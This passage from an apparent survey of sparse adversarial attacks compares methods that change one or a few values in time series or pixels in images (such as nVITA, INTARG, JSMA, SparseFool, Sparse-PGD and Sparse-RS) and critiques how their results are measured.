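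Su, Bao and Zhang tested four forecasting models on three datasets. Each model used 96 values to predict the next 96. The competing attacks treat each window separately, which can produce conflicting changes to the same timestamp, so the researchers picked one of those changes at random. The table shows the average increase in mean squared error. In the transfer tests, the attacker computed the changes on one model and used them against another.

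| Dataset | Unified attack, white-box | Best competitor, white-box | Unified attack, transfer | Best competitor, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 10.9% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Electricity consumption | 25.7% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Road traffic | 9.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

One model, whose error rose by 55.6%, accounts for much of the 25.7% figure. The random choice also put the competitors at a disadvantage. Taking the most common direction for each timestamp would have been just as consistent and would have used information from every window.

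A further test measured how much weaker an attack becomes when its changes must be consistent across windows. Against the TimesNet model on the traffic data, FGSM raised the error by 85.9% when it could change each window differently, but by only 3.8% when it was limited to one randomly chosen change per timestamp. The unified attack raised the error by 15.5%, less than a fifth of the increase from unconstrained FGSM. This is one model and one dataset, but the drop is large enough to cast doubt on other results from attacks that treat each window separately, including the single-value attack.

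The unified attack still requires knowing future values. The last window to contain a given value starts at that value and runs for another 95 steps, and the forecast covers the 96 steps after that. To add up all the gradients, the attacker needs the true series for the next 191 steps, or about eight days of hourly readings. The results therefore measure how much damage a consistent false record could do, not what an attacker could achieve as the data arrive.

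### How sparse attacks choose what to change

Most other sparse attacks on time series also treat each window or series separately. They differ mainly in how they choose which values to change.

**Tree search.** *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes BlackTreeS, which narrows down the position in stages. In a series of 256 values, it would first shift each block of 64 values slightly to find the block that changes the model's score most. It would then repeat this with the four blocks of 16 inside that block, and so on down to single values. Finding one value this way takes 16 queries instead of 256. BlackTreeS keeps the 20 most sensitive blocks at each stage, though, which would take 164 queries.

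The search can miss a sensitive block if two of its values have opposite effects, because shifting both together cancels out those effects. In tests on three classifiers, scoring whole blocks identified the 50 most sensitive positions with 81% to 88% accuracy, compared with 92% to 96% for testing each position separately.

Once BlackTreeS has chosen its positions, it estimates the gradient at each one and changes the values. If the attack fails, it adds more positions, up to a limit of 100. On UWave, a set of gesture recordings with 315 time steps and three variables, it produced the class the attacker wanted in 57.5% of cases, averaged over five classifiers. With the same number of randomly chosen positions, the rate was 27.5%. On two other datasets, the rates were 70.3% for BlackTreeS and 50.3% for random positions, and 93.8% and 82.3%. This comparison, which the single-value experiment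 lacked, shows that the choice of position matters. But because the attack could change up to 100 positions, we can infer little from these results about how often changing one would be enough.

Su, Bao and Zhang describe an attack called AAIM, short for Adversarial Attack with Importance Measuring. It first uses a version of FGSM to compute a change for every time step, then masks time steps to measure how important each one is to the forecast. It keeps the changes at the most important steps and restores the original values elsewhere. The main benefit is a smaller overall perturbation.

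In *Unsupervised one-point attack based on differential evolution*, Yu, Cheng and Ge (2023) use an unsupervised algorithm, which needs no labels, to look for sensitive points in a dataset. They then use differential evolution to attack those points one at a time, and present the results as heatmaps for a range of settings. If the position is fixed and the series has one variable, the attacker only has to find the size of the change.

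nVITA, the attack on forecasting models, instead searches for the position and the size of the change together. Xiao and colleagues tested it with one change per window, using 15 candidates and at most 60 rounds. They also trained a small network to imitate it, using 100 windows that nVITA had already attacked. For each new window, this network predicts which time step nVITA would change and by how much, without querying the target model.

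The table shows results for a convolutional forecasting model at the largest setting, which nominally limits each change to a fifth of the typical range. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of 1.

| Dataset | No attack | Imitation, one value | nVITA, one value | FGSM, every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German electricity use | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.917 | 1.298 |
| New Zealand temperatures | 0.335 | 0.382 | 0.488 | 1.071 |
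| Dollar–yuan exchange rate | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.132 |
| Oil price | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.096 |

On the electricity data, changing one value did 46% as much damage as changing all of them, close to the one-half found for Google shares. But the figure was 21% for temperatures and under 10% for the two financial series, so changing one value doesn't generally do half the damage.

The imitation network did roughly a third as much damage as nVITA on the first two datasets. It took less than a second per window, while nVITA took between 3.5 and 16 seconds. Xiao and colleagues could narrow the gap in damage by multiplying the predicted changes by 1.75, but the enlarged changes may exceed the limit set for nVITA. On the exchange-rate and oil data, the network picked the same time step as nVITA at most 20% of the time.

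The imitation saves queries only if the attacker uses it on many windows beyond the 100 training examples. With 15 candidates and 60 rounds, nVITA makes about 900 queries per window, so producing those examples takes about 90,000. At the smallest setting, the imitation did more damage than nVITA on two of the temperature models, which suggests that nVITA's short search often missed the best change.

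**Related series.** Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, consider an attacker who can't touch the target series at all. To mislead the forecast for one share, for example, the attacker might trade in other shares that the model also uses. The basic version of the attack has three steps:

1. Use projected gradient descent to find changes to all the other series that push the target's forecast towards a chosen value.
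2. For each series, add up the sizes of its changes over time.
3. Keep the changes in the few series with the largest totals and remove the rest.

The attack is sparse because it limits how many series it changes, but it may alter every time step in those series. On electricity data with ten series, changing one series raised the error in the target's forecast by 20%, and changing five raised it by 102%. A second version learns a probability distribution over changes and samples from it. When allowed to change up to half the series, this version more than tripled the error.

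On traffic data, the basic attack failed when it could change only a few series. The error fell from 0.228 to 0.219 with one altered series and to 0.215 with three, then rose to 0.464 with nine. This may be partly because the attack computes its changes as if it could alter every series, then keeps only the series with the largest changes, which aren't necessarily the most damaging.

### Attacking data as they arrive

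If nobody can edit a reading once it is stored, a live attacker can change only the newest value, and so has to choose when to attack instead of which entry to change.

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice of timing in forecasts of household electricity use. The attacker has white-box access to the model but sees only a rolling buffer of recent data. Each forecast comes with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a given probability. INTARG records the widths of recent intervals. For an attack rate of about 10%, it attacks when the current interval is among the widest 10% of recent ones, using FGSM or an iterative version of it.

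On data from 25 houses in Texas, the forecasting error at the attacked moments was 0.230 under INTARG with FGSM at ε = 0.05, and 0.098 under an attack that struck about as often but ignored the intervals. In INTARG's best case, the error was 2.42 times that under the other attack.

INTARG strikes when the interval is wide, which is when the model is least certain, although Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say it strikes when the model is confident. The Atari attack by Qu and colleagues did pick frames in which the agent was confident.

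This matters because uncertain forecasts tend to be worse even without an attack, and many of the strikes came at times of peak demand. Tripling ε raised INTARG's error only from 0.230 to 0.257, while the other attack's error rose from 0.098 to 0.161. Extending both trends back to an ε of zero gives errors of about 0.22 for INTARG and 0.07 for the other attack. Much of INTARG's apparent advantage was therefore probably present before any tampering. Measuring the error of the clean forecasts at the same moments would show how much.

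The overlap problem can also occur when an attack alters a whole window at one moment and leaves the next window clean, because the past readings that both windows share then have two different values. The table shows what each attack assumes.

| Attack | What the attacker sees of the model | What data the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temporally unified attack | Gradients of the target or of a substitute | The whole series, including later values |
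| BlackTreeS | Scores | The complete series, before the model classifies it |
| AAIM | Gradients | The complete window and the true future values |
| One-point attack of 2023 | Outputs | A dataset in which to look for sensitive points |
| nVITA | Forecasts | The complete window, before the forecast |
| Imitation of nVITA | Nothing during the attack, but 100 attacked windows beforehand | The complete window, before the forecast |
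| Attack on related series | Gradients | The recent history of all the series |
| INTARG | Gradients and prediction intervals | Recent values up to the present |

Most of these attackers can wait until a window is complete and then edit any position in it. That is plausible for a stored file, but not for a live stream whose earlier values are already fixed.

### Spikes in plots and pixels in photographs

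A single altered value probably stands out more in a plotted series than a single altered pixel does in a photograph. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *TSFool* by changing one pixel of an ImageNet photograph and one value of a heartbeat recording, each by 37.72%. The pixel is hard to find, but the spike in the heartbeat is obvious.

One changed value is likely to be easier to see in the heartbeat series than one changed pixel in the photograph, because the series has only 96 values and the photograph has tens of thousands of pixels. A plot also joins neighbouring values with lines, so one wrong value produces a spike with two long, steep sides. Making the series longer doesn't reduce the height of the spike.

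Still, Wang and colleagues describe the comparison as a toy case, and a pair of pictures can't show how often people would notice such changes. Their studies with 65 volunteers instead tested a measure of how well an altered series blends in with others of its class. A direct test would show people clean and altered examples of both kinds, with changes of several sizes, and count how often they spotted the alteration.

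An attacker altering a series can also choose between one large change and many small ones. Xiao and colleagues argue that dense changes are more visible in a series than in an image, and their plots show FGSM turning a series into a sawtooth. nVITA leaves most of the line untouched. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) proposes an attack between these extremes, which mainly changes shapelets, the short stretches that best distinguish one class from another. It reports that these changes are less perceptible than those made by traditional attacks. These judgements rest largely on example plots and numerical measures.

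Ding and colleagues tested automatic detection with an autoencoder, a network that tries to reproduce its input, and flagged any series it reproduced badly. On UWave, it flagged 14.3% of the series altered by BlackTreeS, compared with at least 91.8% for the other black-box attacks. When BlackTreeS altered the same number of values at random positions, the detector flagged 49.8%, so the number of altered values doesn't fully explain its lower detection rate. A filter that compares each value with its neighbours might give quite different results.

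A spike's visibility also depends on how much the series already fluctuates. The change of $10.42 in the Google experiment was two standard deviations of the daily price changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, the price would move at least that much on one or two days in every 30 without an attack. But the attack adds $10.42 to whatever movement the day already had. If the price had risen by $5 that day, the total would be $15.42, and a movement that large would occur only about once in 300 days. Real share prices make large moves more often than a bell curve predicts, which makes an attack harder to notice.

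Changing one difference between consecutive prices puts a lasting step in the price plot, which could pass for a reaction to news. Changing a single price looks much more like an error in the record, because the plot jumps and then reverses the next day.

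## How to find the entry that matters most

An attacker who can change only one entry can choose it by trying every entry, masking each one with a neutral value, following the gradient, or learning from earlier attacks which entries to try first. The table shows how many runs of the model the first three methods need.

| Method | 32 × 32 colour image | 227 × 227 colour image | Window of 30 values |
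|---|---|---|---|
| Try every entry at its extreme values | 8,192 | 412,232 | 60 |
| Mask every entry in turn | 1,025 | 51,530 | 31 |
| Rank by gradient, then test the top entry | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The masking figures include one run on the original input. The last row counts computing a gradient as three runs, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does. The number of runs for a learned order varies, because the attacker stops as soon as a change works.

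### Trying every entry

A grey pixel has two extreme values, black and white, while a colour pixel has eight, because each of its three channels can be at its minimum or maximum. Testing all eight colours at each of the 1,024 positions in a 32 × 32 image takes 8,192 queries. Differential evolution took more in the experiments of Su and colleagues, where successful attacks on CIFAR-10 images used 12,400 to 20,000 queries on average for a single target class. Testing every colour and position also covers all nine wrong classes at once, since every query returns the scores of all classes.

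For a 227 × 227 photograph, the full trial takes 412,232 queries, 16 times the average for differential evolution on ImageNet. Whether this is too many depends mostly on who runs the model. Alatalo and colleagues ran their small tissue classifier on about 32,000 altered patches per second, and at that speed 8,192 queries take a quarter of a second. Someone testing their own network can easily run the full trial, but an attacker who pays for each query may not be able to afford it.

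The full trial skips nearly all the possible colours, since it tests only eight of the 16.8 million at each pixel. In a linear model this loses nothing. The margin changes at a constant rate along each channel, so it is always lowest at one end of the range. In a nonlinear model, the worst value can lie in between. Suppose the margin depends on the brightness v of one grey pixel as follows:

m(v) = 1 − 6v(1 − v)

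The margin is 1 when the pixel is black or white, but −0.5 when it is mid-grey, so testing only black and white would make this pixel look harmless.

Some evidence suggests that extreme colours are usually good enough. On breast-tissue slides, the most damaging pixel was often pure yellow, one of the eight extreme colours, and otherwise close to yellow. On breast ultrasound images, black pixels alone changed more of the network's answers than a one-pixel attack did. RISOPA can find a damaging intermediate colour, but only at a pixel that already does some damage at an extreme value, so it would probably miss the mid-grey pixel described above.

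Attackers can also save queries by skipping positions. Testing every second pixel in every second row takes a quarter of the queries, but it can miss most of the best pixels, even though damaging pixels tend to cluster. On the breast-tissue classifier, nearly all the best pixels had even row and column numbers, so this search would have found nearly all of them if it started on an even row and column, and nearly none otherwise.

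### Masking entries in turn

Masking replaces an entry with a neutral value, such as zero or the average of its neighbours, and records how much the margin changes. The forecasting attack AAIM uses masking to decide which time steps to keep. Masking amounts to a full trial with one new value per entry, so on a colour image it takes about an eighth as much computation as testing all the extreme colours.

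Replacing an entry with zero measures how much the model relies on the entry's current value, but an attacker needs to know what other values would do. Suppose a linear model gives two entries weights of −3 and 1, their values are 0.1 and 0.9, and both must stay between 0 and 1. Replacing each with zero in turn changes the margin by 0.3 and 0.9, so the second entry looks more important. But raising the first entry to 1 lowers the margin by 2.7, while changing the second can lower it by at most 0.9.

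Masking is especially misleading for entries that already hold the neutral value. When Kügler and colleagues experimented on black-and-white images of lines, most of the damaging pixels were in the empty background. Replacing a background pixel with the background colour changes nothing, so masking would have given those pixels a score of zero.

### Ranking entries by gradient

The gradient measures every entry's influence at once. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used it to build the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The Jacobian is a table with one row for each class and one column for each entry. Each number is the rate at which that class's score changes as that entry increases.

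To push an image towards a target class, JSMA calculates two numbers for each pixel. Call the rate for the target class α, and the sum of the rates for all the other classes β. The pixel's saliency is

S = 0 if α < 0 or β > 0, and otherwise S = α · |β|

A pixel therefore scores highly if brightening it raises the target class and lowers the others. A second map with the signs reversed ranks pixels to darken. The attack then works as follows:

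1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
2. Choose the pixels with the highest saliency.
3. Raise them by 1, the full range from black to white.
4. Stop if the network now outputs the target class. Otherwise return to step 1, up to a set number of rounds.

In practice, JSMA chooses two pixels at a time, because few pixels meet both conditions alone. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each has a saliency of zero, but together they have α = 4.5, β = −5.9 and a saliency of 26.55. These rates must refer to the raw scores, because probabilities add up to one, so their rates would add up to zero and a pixel would meet either both conditions or neither.

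On handwritten digits, JSMA produced the chosen class 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. This is good evidence that gradients can guide a long series of changes, but much weaker evidence that the top-ranked pixel is the best one. If JSMA chooses badly, it wastes two of roughly 32 pixels and computes a new Jacobian, whereas an attacker who can change only one entry can't correct a bad choice.

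JSMA's saliency also ignores how far a pixel can move. A pixel at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, but it gets the same score as a black pixel with the same rates. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a score that takes the available range into account:

Φ = Σ max(−g(1 − x), g·x), summed over the pixel's colour channels

Here x is a channel's current value and g is the margin's gradient with respect to it. Suppose a pixel has the colour (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and gradients (−1, 2, 0.5). Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 0.8, and reducing green and blue to 0 should lower it by 1 and 0.45 respectively. The total predicted drop is 2.25, and the suggested colour is pure red.

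### Why a steep entry can do little damage

Even this score assumes that the gradient stays the same across the pixel's whole range. Suppose a network's margin depends on two black pixels, a and b, whose values can rise from 0 to 1:

m = 1 − 5 · min(a, 0.06) − 1.2b

Pixel a has a slope of −5, but its effect stops growing once it reaches 0.06, while pixel b keeps its slope of −1.2 all the way to white.

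| Largest change allowed | Drop in margin from a | Drop in margin from b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The gradient predicts that turning pixel a white will lower the margin by 5, but the margin falls by only 0.3 and the network still answers correctly. Turning pixel b white lowers the margin to −0.2, so the network gives the wrong answer. Ranking by gradient picks pixel a, which is the better choice only when changes must be smaller than 0.25.

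Gradients can also make a decisive entry look unimportant. Papernot and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute the logical function AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. At the input (1, 0), the gradient for the second entry is small, yet raising that entry to 1 flips the answer. Most of the change happens as the second entry rises from 0.37 to 0.43, which takes the output from 0.11 to 0.95.

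The limit given earlier for such errors is λC/2 for one pixel, where C is the number of colour channels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* derives it from λ, the maximum rate at which the pixel's gradient can change as its colour changes. After the colour has moved a distance t, the gradient has changed by at most λt, so over a full move of length d the change averages at most λd/2. Multiplying by d gives an error of at most λd²/2. Each channel can move by at most 1, so d² is at most C.

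The largest possible error in this argument grows with d², which helps explain why gradients suit dense attacks better than single-entry ones. If a grey pixel moves by 1 instead of 0.01, the predicted effect is 100 times as large, but the largest possible error is 10,000 times as large.

The bound guarantees the ranking of two pixels only if their predicted drops differ by more than the sum of their error limits. For two colour pixels with λ = 1, the drops must differ by more than 3, and many images start with a margin smaller than that.

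The bound requires a gradient that changes smoothly. In the example above, the slope for pixel a jumps from −5 to 0, so no value of λ is large enough. Many real networks have similar jumps, because they replace negative numbers with zero between layers. The paper doesn't estimate λ for any network, but it measures how good the predictions are.

### How often the gradient is right

For these measurements, the researchers ran an attack that changes several pixels and paused it before its 1,000th step. They took 64 images on which the attack hadn't yet fooled the model. In each image, they tried changing each remaining pixel to the colour indicated by its gradient, and compared the actual changes in margin with the predicted ones.

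This comparison produced the correlations given earlier, which ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models and from −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet models. Even at 0.28, the predictions account for only about 8% of the variation in the true changes.

The nine CIFAR-10 models were all trained to resist dense attacks, which may have made their gradients unusually well behaved. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a correlation of −0.09 between predicted and real drops, and the lowest ImageNet figure, −0.21, also came from a normally trained network. Two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse attacks had correlations of −0.13 and −0.29. Most of the one-pixel attacks described so far targeted normally trained networks, where a larger predicted drop went with a slightly smaller real one.

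The top of the ranking matters most to a single-entry attacker. The table gives average changes in margin for four of the networks, and a negative change helps the attacker.

| Network | Predicted change, top 0.1% of pixels | True change, top 0.1% of pixels | True change, most other pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First CIFAR-10 network | −0.461 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| Second CIFAR-10 network | −0.564 | −0.110 | −0.013 |
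| First ImageNet network | −0.074 | +0.020 | +0.003 |
| Second ImageNet network | −0.079 | +0.053 | +0.006 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the top-ranked pixels did only a sixth to a fifth of the predicted damage, but still much more than changing most other pixels. On ImageNet, changing the top-ranked pixels made the network's correct answer more secure.

The gradient was somewhat better at choosing a colour. It picked the most damaging of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 models and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. An attacker could use the gradient to choose one colour for each pixel and then test every pixel. For a 32 × 32 image, this takes 1,024 trials instead of 8,192, but it misses the best colour for most pixels.

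All these figures come from the middle of multi-pixel searches, on images that had withstood hundreds of steps. Applying them to a single change on a clean image is an inference, and gradients may do better there. On the nine CIFAR-10 models, changes proposed using the gradient were 2.9 to 10.8 times as likely to improve the attack as random ones before step 100, but only 2.1 to 4.6 times as likely before step 1,000. Even the earlier measurements were on images with several altered pixels. Repeating the test on clean images would take only about a thousand queries per CIFAR-10 image.

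### Learning an order in which to try pixels

The order of the trials greatly affects how many queries an attacker needs to find a first success. If s of N candidate changes work, testing the candidates in random order takes (N + 1)/(s + 1) queries on average to find one that works. With 8,192 candidates, that is about 4,097 queries if only one works and 819 if nine do.

In *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (PLDI 2023), Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen use a set of training images to learn a better order for testing pixel changes. They begin with a sketch, a program that tests the changes but has some of its conditions left blank. Their tool, OPPSLA, fills in the blanks with conditions about the image's pixels and the classifier's output. For example, if changing a pixel sharply lowered the score of the correct class, a condition might move that pixel's neighbours earlier in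 the order.

OPPSLA chooses the conditions with a random search inspired by the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. This kind of search randomly alters the program and usually keeps the change if the new program needs fewer queries. It occasionally keeps a worse program too, to avoid getting stuck.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen matched or beat the best existing success rates, often with about a tenth of the queries. A tenfold reduction would bring Su and colleagues' CIFAR-10 averages down to between 1,240 and 2,000 queries, within the few thousand that Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen consider a realistic limit for many attackers.

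Learning the conditions also takes queries, because the tool has to try its programs on the training images. This saves queries overall only if the attacker runs many attacks. But the finished programs also work on other classifiers, so an attacker could learn the order on their own network and use it against someone else's.

Testing candidates in a good order doesn't save queries on images where no candidate works. Suppose one image in three is vulnerable and a learned order finds a working change after 400 queries. If the attacker tests all 8,192 candidates on the other two images, the average is about 5,600 queries per image. Averages that include only successful attacks can therefore greatly understate the number of queries an attack needs.

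### Entries that matter only together

The methods so far all judge entries one at a time. Statisticians call this one-factor-at-a-time analysis, and researchers who study how a model's output depends on its inputs have long criticised it because it misses interactions. Two entries interact when the effect of changing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) puts gradient-based methods in the same category.

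The standard example is exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Here is a version with continuous values. Two entries, a and b, can each lie anywhere between −1 (dark) and 1 (bright), and the margin is

m = 1 + 2ab

The network makes its worst error when one entry is fully bright and the other fully dark. The table shows the lowest margin an attacker can reach from three starting points.

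| Starting values (a, b) | Original margin | Changing only a | Changing only b | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At (0, 0), both gradients are zero and changing either entry alone has no effect, so a full trial, masking and the gradient would all show both entries as irrelevant. But changing both together makes the network give a wrong answer.

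This is the right answer for an attacker who can change only one entry, since no single change works. But it is a mistake to use the ranking to choose two entries to change, or to conclude from it that the network ignores both.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, showed that changing one entry at a time can leave most of the input space unexplored. If each input is a point in a cube, changing one entry at a time from the centre can reach the middle of a face but never a corner, so all the tested points lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. This ball fills about half the cube in three dimensions, 0.25% in ten, and about two parts in 100 trillion for a window of 30 values. Saltelli (2016) describes one-at-a-time testing as "total blindness" to what a model does when all its inputs can vary.

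This criticism applies to broad claims about which entries a network uses, but not to the single-entry problem itself, because the attacker, like each one-at-a-time trial, can change only one entry.

Sobol indices are a common way to measure interactions. Ilya Sobol' set out the full method in 1993, according to Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The future of sensitivity analysis*. The idea is to vary all the entries at random and divide the variance of the output Y among them. Each entry Xᵢ gets two indices:

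first-order: Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / V(Y)

total: Tᵢ = 1 − V(E[Y | all entries except Xᵢ]) / V(Y)

V is the variance and E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when Xᵢ is fixed. The first-order index measures an entry's effect by itself, and the total index adds all its interactions with other entries. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains that an entry has no real influence only if its total index is close to zero.

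In the exclusive-or example, suppose a and b vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. For any fixed a, the positive and negative values of b cancel out, so the average margin is 1 and the first-order index of a is 0. Fixing b doesn't change the average either, so the total index of a is 1. By symmetry, b has the same indices. All the variance comes from the interaction, and the total indices show that both entries matter.

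*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses both indices to explain the decisions of black-box models. Sobol indices assume that the entries vary independently, as *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) points out, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. The total index also doesn't identify which other entries an entry interacts with.

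An attacker could find the damaging pairs by testing every pair. This takes 1,740 queries for a window of 30 values with two directions for each entry, and about 33.5 million for a 32 × 32 colour image with eight colours for each pixel.

Strong interactions between pixels may be rare in image classifiers. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also tested swaps, in which the attack restores one altered pixel and changes another. The sum of the two separate effects correlated with the effect of the swap at 0.95 to 1.00, so the effects were close to additive. But the correlation over a sample of swaps can be high even if a few pairs interact strongly, and an attacker would look for those pairs.

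### Most influential for which input, range and loss

The exclusive-or table also shows that an entry's influence depends on the input. At (1, 0), changing b causes an error and changing a does nothing, although the formula treats the two entries identically. An average over many inputs can hide this. If a pixel changes the network's answer on one image in 1,000, its Sobol indices may be close to zero, but for that one image it may be the best pixel to attack.

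An entry's influence also depends on how much its value can change. Of the two black pixels in the earlier example, a is more influential for changes below 0.25 and b for larger ones. Razavi and colleagues warn that sensitivity analysis results can depend heavily on the size of the change, and that people generally overlook this.

Which entry matters most also depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose a network scores an image at 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". Changing one pixel raises "dog" to 3.5, and changing another raises "ship" to 3.2. The first pixel is better for an untargeted attack because it lowers the margin further, to −0.5 instead of −0.2. An attacker who wants the answer "ship" needs the second pixel.

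The "most impactful entry" in the Google share-price experiment is the day on which a change of a fixed size, at most $10.42, most increases the loss for that window's label. It could be a different day if the change were smaller, or if the attacker always wanted the network to output "buy".

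## Attacks that may change several pixels

An attacker who may change one pixel of a 32 × 32 image can try every position in turn. With a larger L0 budget k, the attacker has to choose a set of pixels, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly with k. In the last column of the table, each changed pixel can take any of the eight extreme colours.

| Pixels changed | Sets of positions | Candidates with eight colours per pixel |
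|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| 3 | 178 million | 91 billion |
| 20 | 5.5 × 10⁴¹ | 6.3 × 10⁵⁹ |

Alatalo and colleagues' tissue classifier processes 32,000 images per second. It would take 33 days to get through the second row, and no computer could finish the third.

One shortcut is to find the best single pixel, change it, then look for the best second pixel, and so on. For 20 pixels this takes about 162,000 runs of the network, but it can miss pixels that work only in combination. GreedyPixel uses fewer runs by ranking the pixels once, using the gradient on the original image, and never revising the order. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* limited it to 20 pixels, nine CIFAR-10 networks still classified 48% to 69% of the images correctly. A search that could revise its choices reduced the same networks' accuracy to between 3% and 12%.

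### Turning the count into a smooth function

The number of changed entries jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as one entry changes even slightly, so it has no useful gradient. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) replaced the count with the total size of the changes. When the decision boundary is flat, changing only the entry with the largest weight reaches it with the smallest total change.

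SparseFool first uses a dense attack to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, and treats the boundary as flat around that point. It changes the image entry with the largest weight until the image reaches this flat approximation or the entry reaches the limit of its legal range, then moves to the entry with the next largest weight. Because real boundaries curve, the network may still classify the resulting image correctly, in which case the attack starts again from that image.

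An earlier attack that ignored the legal range of pixel values fooled an ImageNet network almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. When Modas and colleagues clipped the altered pixels to that range, the success rate fell to 13%.

"SparseFool: A Few Pixels Make a Big Difference" also compares SparseFool with the one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues, adding pixels to that attack one at a time until it succeeded. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the one-pixel attack typically needed about two pixels and SparseFool 11 to 13, but SparseFool was 240 to 300 times as fast. On handwritten digits, the one-pixel attack needed about 74 pixels and SparseFool 13. The one-pixel attack uses differential evolution, which seems to work well when one or two pixels are enough and badly when dozens are needed, although the attack was tested on only 100 images.

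Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, use a much closer approximation to the count. For a perturbation δ, they calculate

count ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, and no change counts as 0. The function is about 1,000 times as steep at 0.01 as at 0.5, so gradient descent pushes small changes towards zero and hardly affects large ones. The attack works as follows:

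1. Compute the gradient of the loss plus the approximate count, divided by the number of entries. The loss is the margin plus 1 while the network is right, and zero once it is wrong.
2. Take a step that lowers this total, and clip the image to legal values.
3. Reset every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. Raise the threshold slightly if the network is now wrong, and lower it slightly if the network is right.
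5. Repeat 1,000 times, and keep the misclassified image with the fewest changes.

Once the network makes an error, the loss is zero and only the number of changes matters. The attack then removes changes until the network is correct again, and goes back to looking for an error.

σ-zero counts colour values, not pixels. On four CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, the median number of changes was between 11 and 32 out of 3,072 values. On four ImageNet networks it was between 3 and 23, although the images are far larger. These medians appear to include images that the networks had already misclassified, which need no changes, so they probably understate what an attack on a correctly classified image requires.

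### Separating the positions from the values

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, adapt projected gradient descent to sparse changes. They write the perturbation as a product of two parts:

δ = p · m

Here p holds a proposed colour change for every pixel in the image, and m is a mask with a 1 for each pixel in use and a 0 for all the others. The attack updates both:

1. Give every pixel a random colour change and a random score.
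2. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 elsewhere.
3. Run the network on the altered image and compute the gradient of the loss.
4. Move the colour changes by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, within the legal range.
5. Adjust the scores, raising those of pixels whose proposed changes should increase the loss according to the gradient.
6. Return to step 2 until the network makes an error or the iterations run out.

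The mask depends only on the order of the scores, so it can get stuck. Suppose k = 1 and three pixels have scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. If an update moves the second score to 0.75, the mask still selects the first pixel. When the mask stays the same for three rounds in a row, the attack draws new random scores.

Step 4 has two versions. The "projected" version updates only the pixels in the mask, which refines the current choice. The "unprojected" version updates the proposed colours of all the pixels, so a pixel that enters the mask later already has a colour that may help the attack. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of five pixels, the projected version was stronger, leaving 8.7% of images correctly classified compared with 18.6% for the unprojected one. On some other networks, the unprojected version was slightly stronger.

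### Keeping only the swaps that help

Sparse-RS, the black-box attack by Croce and colleagues, uses no gradients. It starts by giving k random pixels random extreme colours. At each step it restores some of them, changes the same number of other pixels, and runs the network. It keeps the new set if the margin has fallen and otherwise returns to the old one. It swaps many pixels at first and fewer later.

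In 2020 Sparse-RS, a simple search, beat gradient-based attacks. With a budget of 50 pixels, it made a VGG network misclassify about 98% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 87.0% for an older form of projected gradient descent. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS made the network misclassify every photograph, using an average of 171 queries and a median of 25.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses an idealised calculation to show why the rule for keeping swaps is so powerful. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels help the attacker, and the network makes an error once any ten of them are among the 20 changed pixels. Testing unrelated random sets of 20 would take at least 70 million tries on average. Swapping one pixel at a time and keeping every improvement would take about 300, because the search never loses a helpful pixel it has found. The calculation assumes that the pixels'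 effects add up, which was close to true in the paper's measurements on real networks.

### Why the standard test combines three attacks

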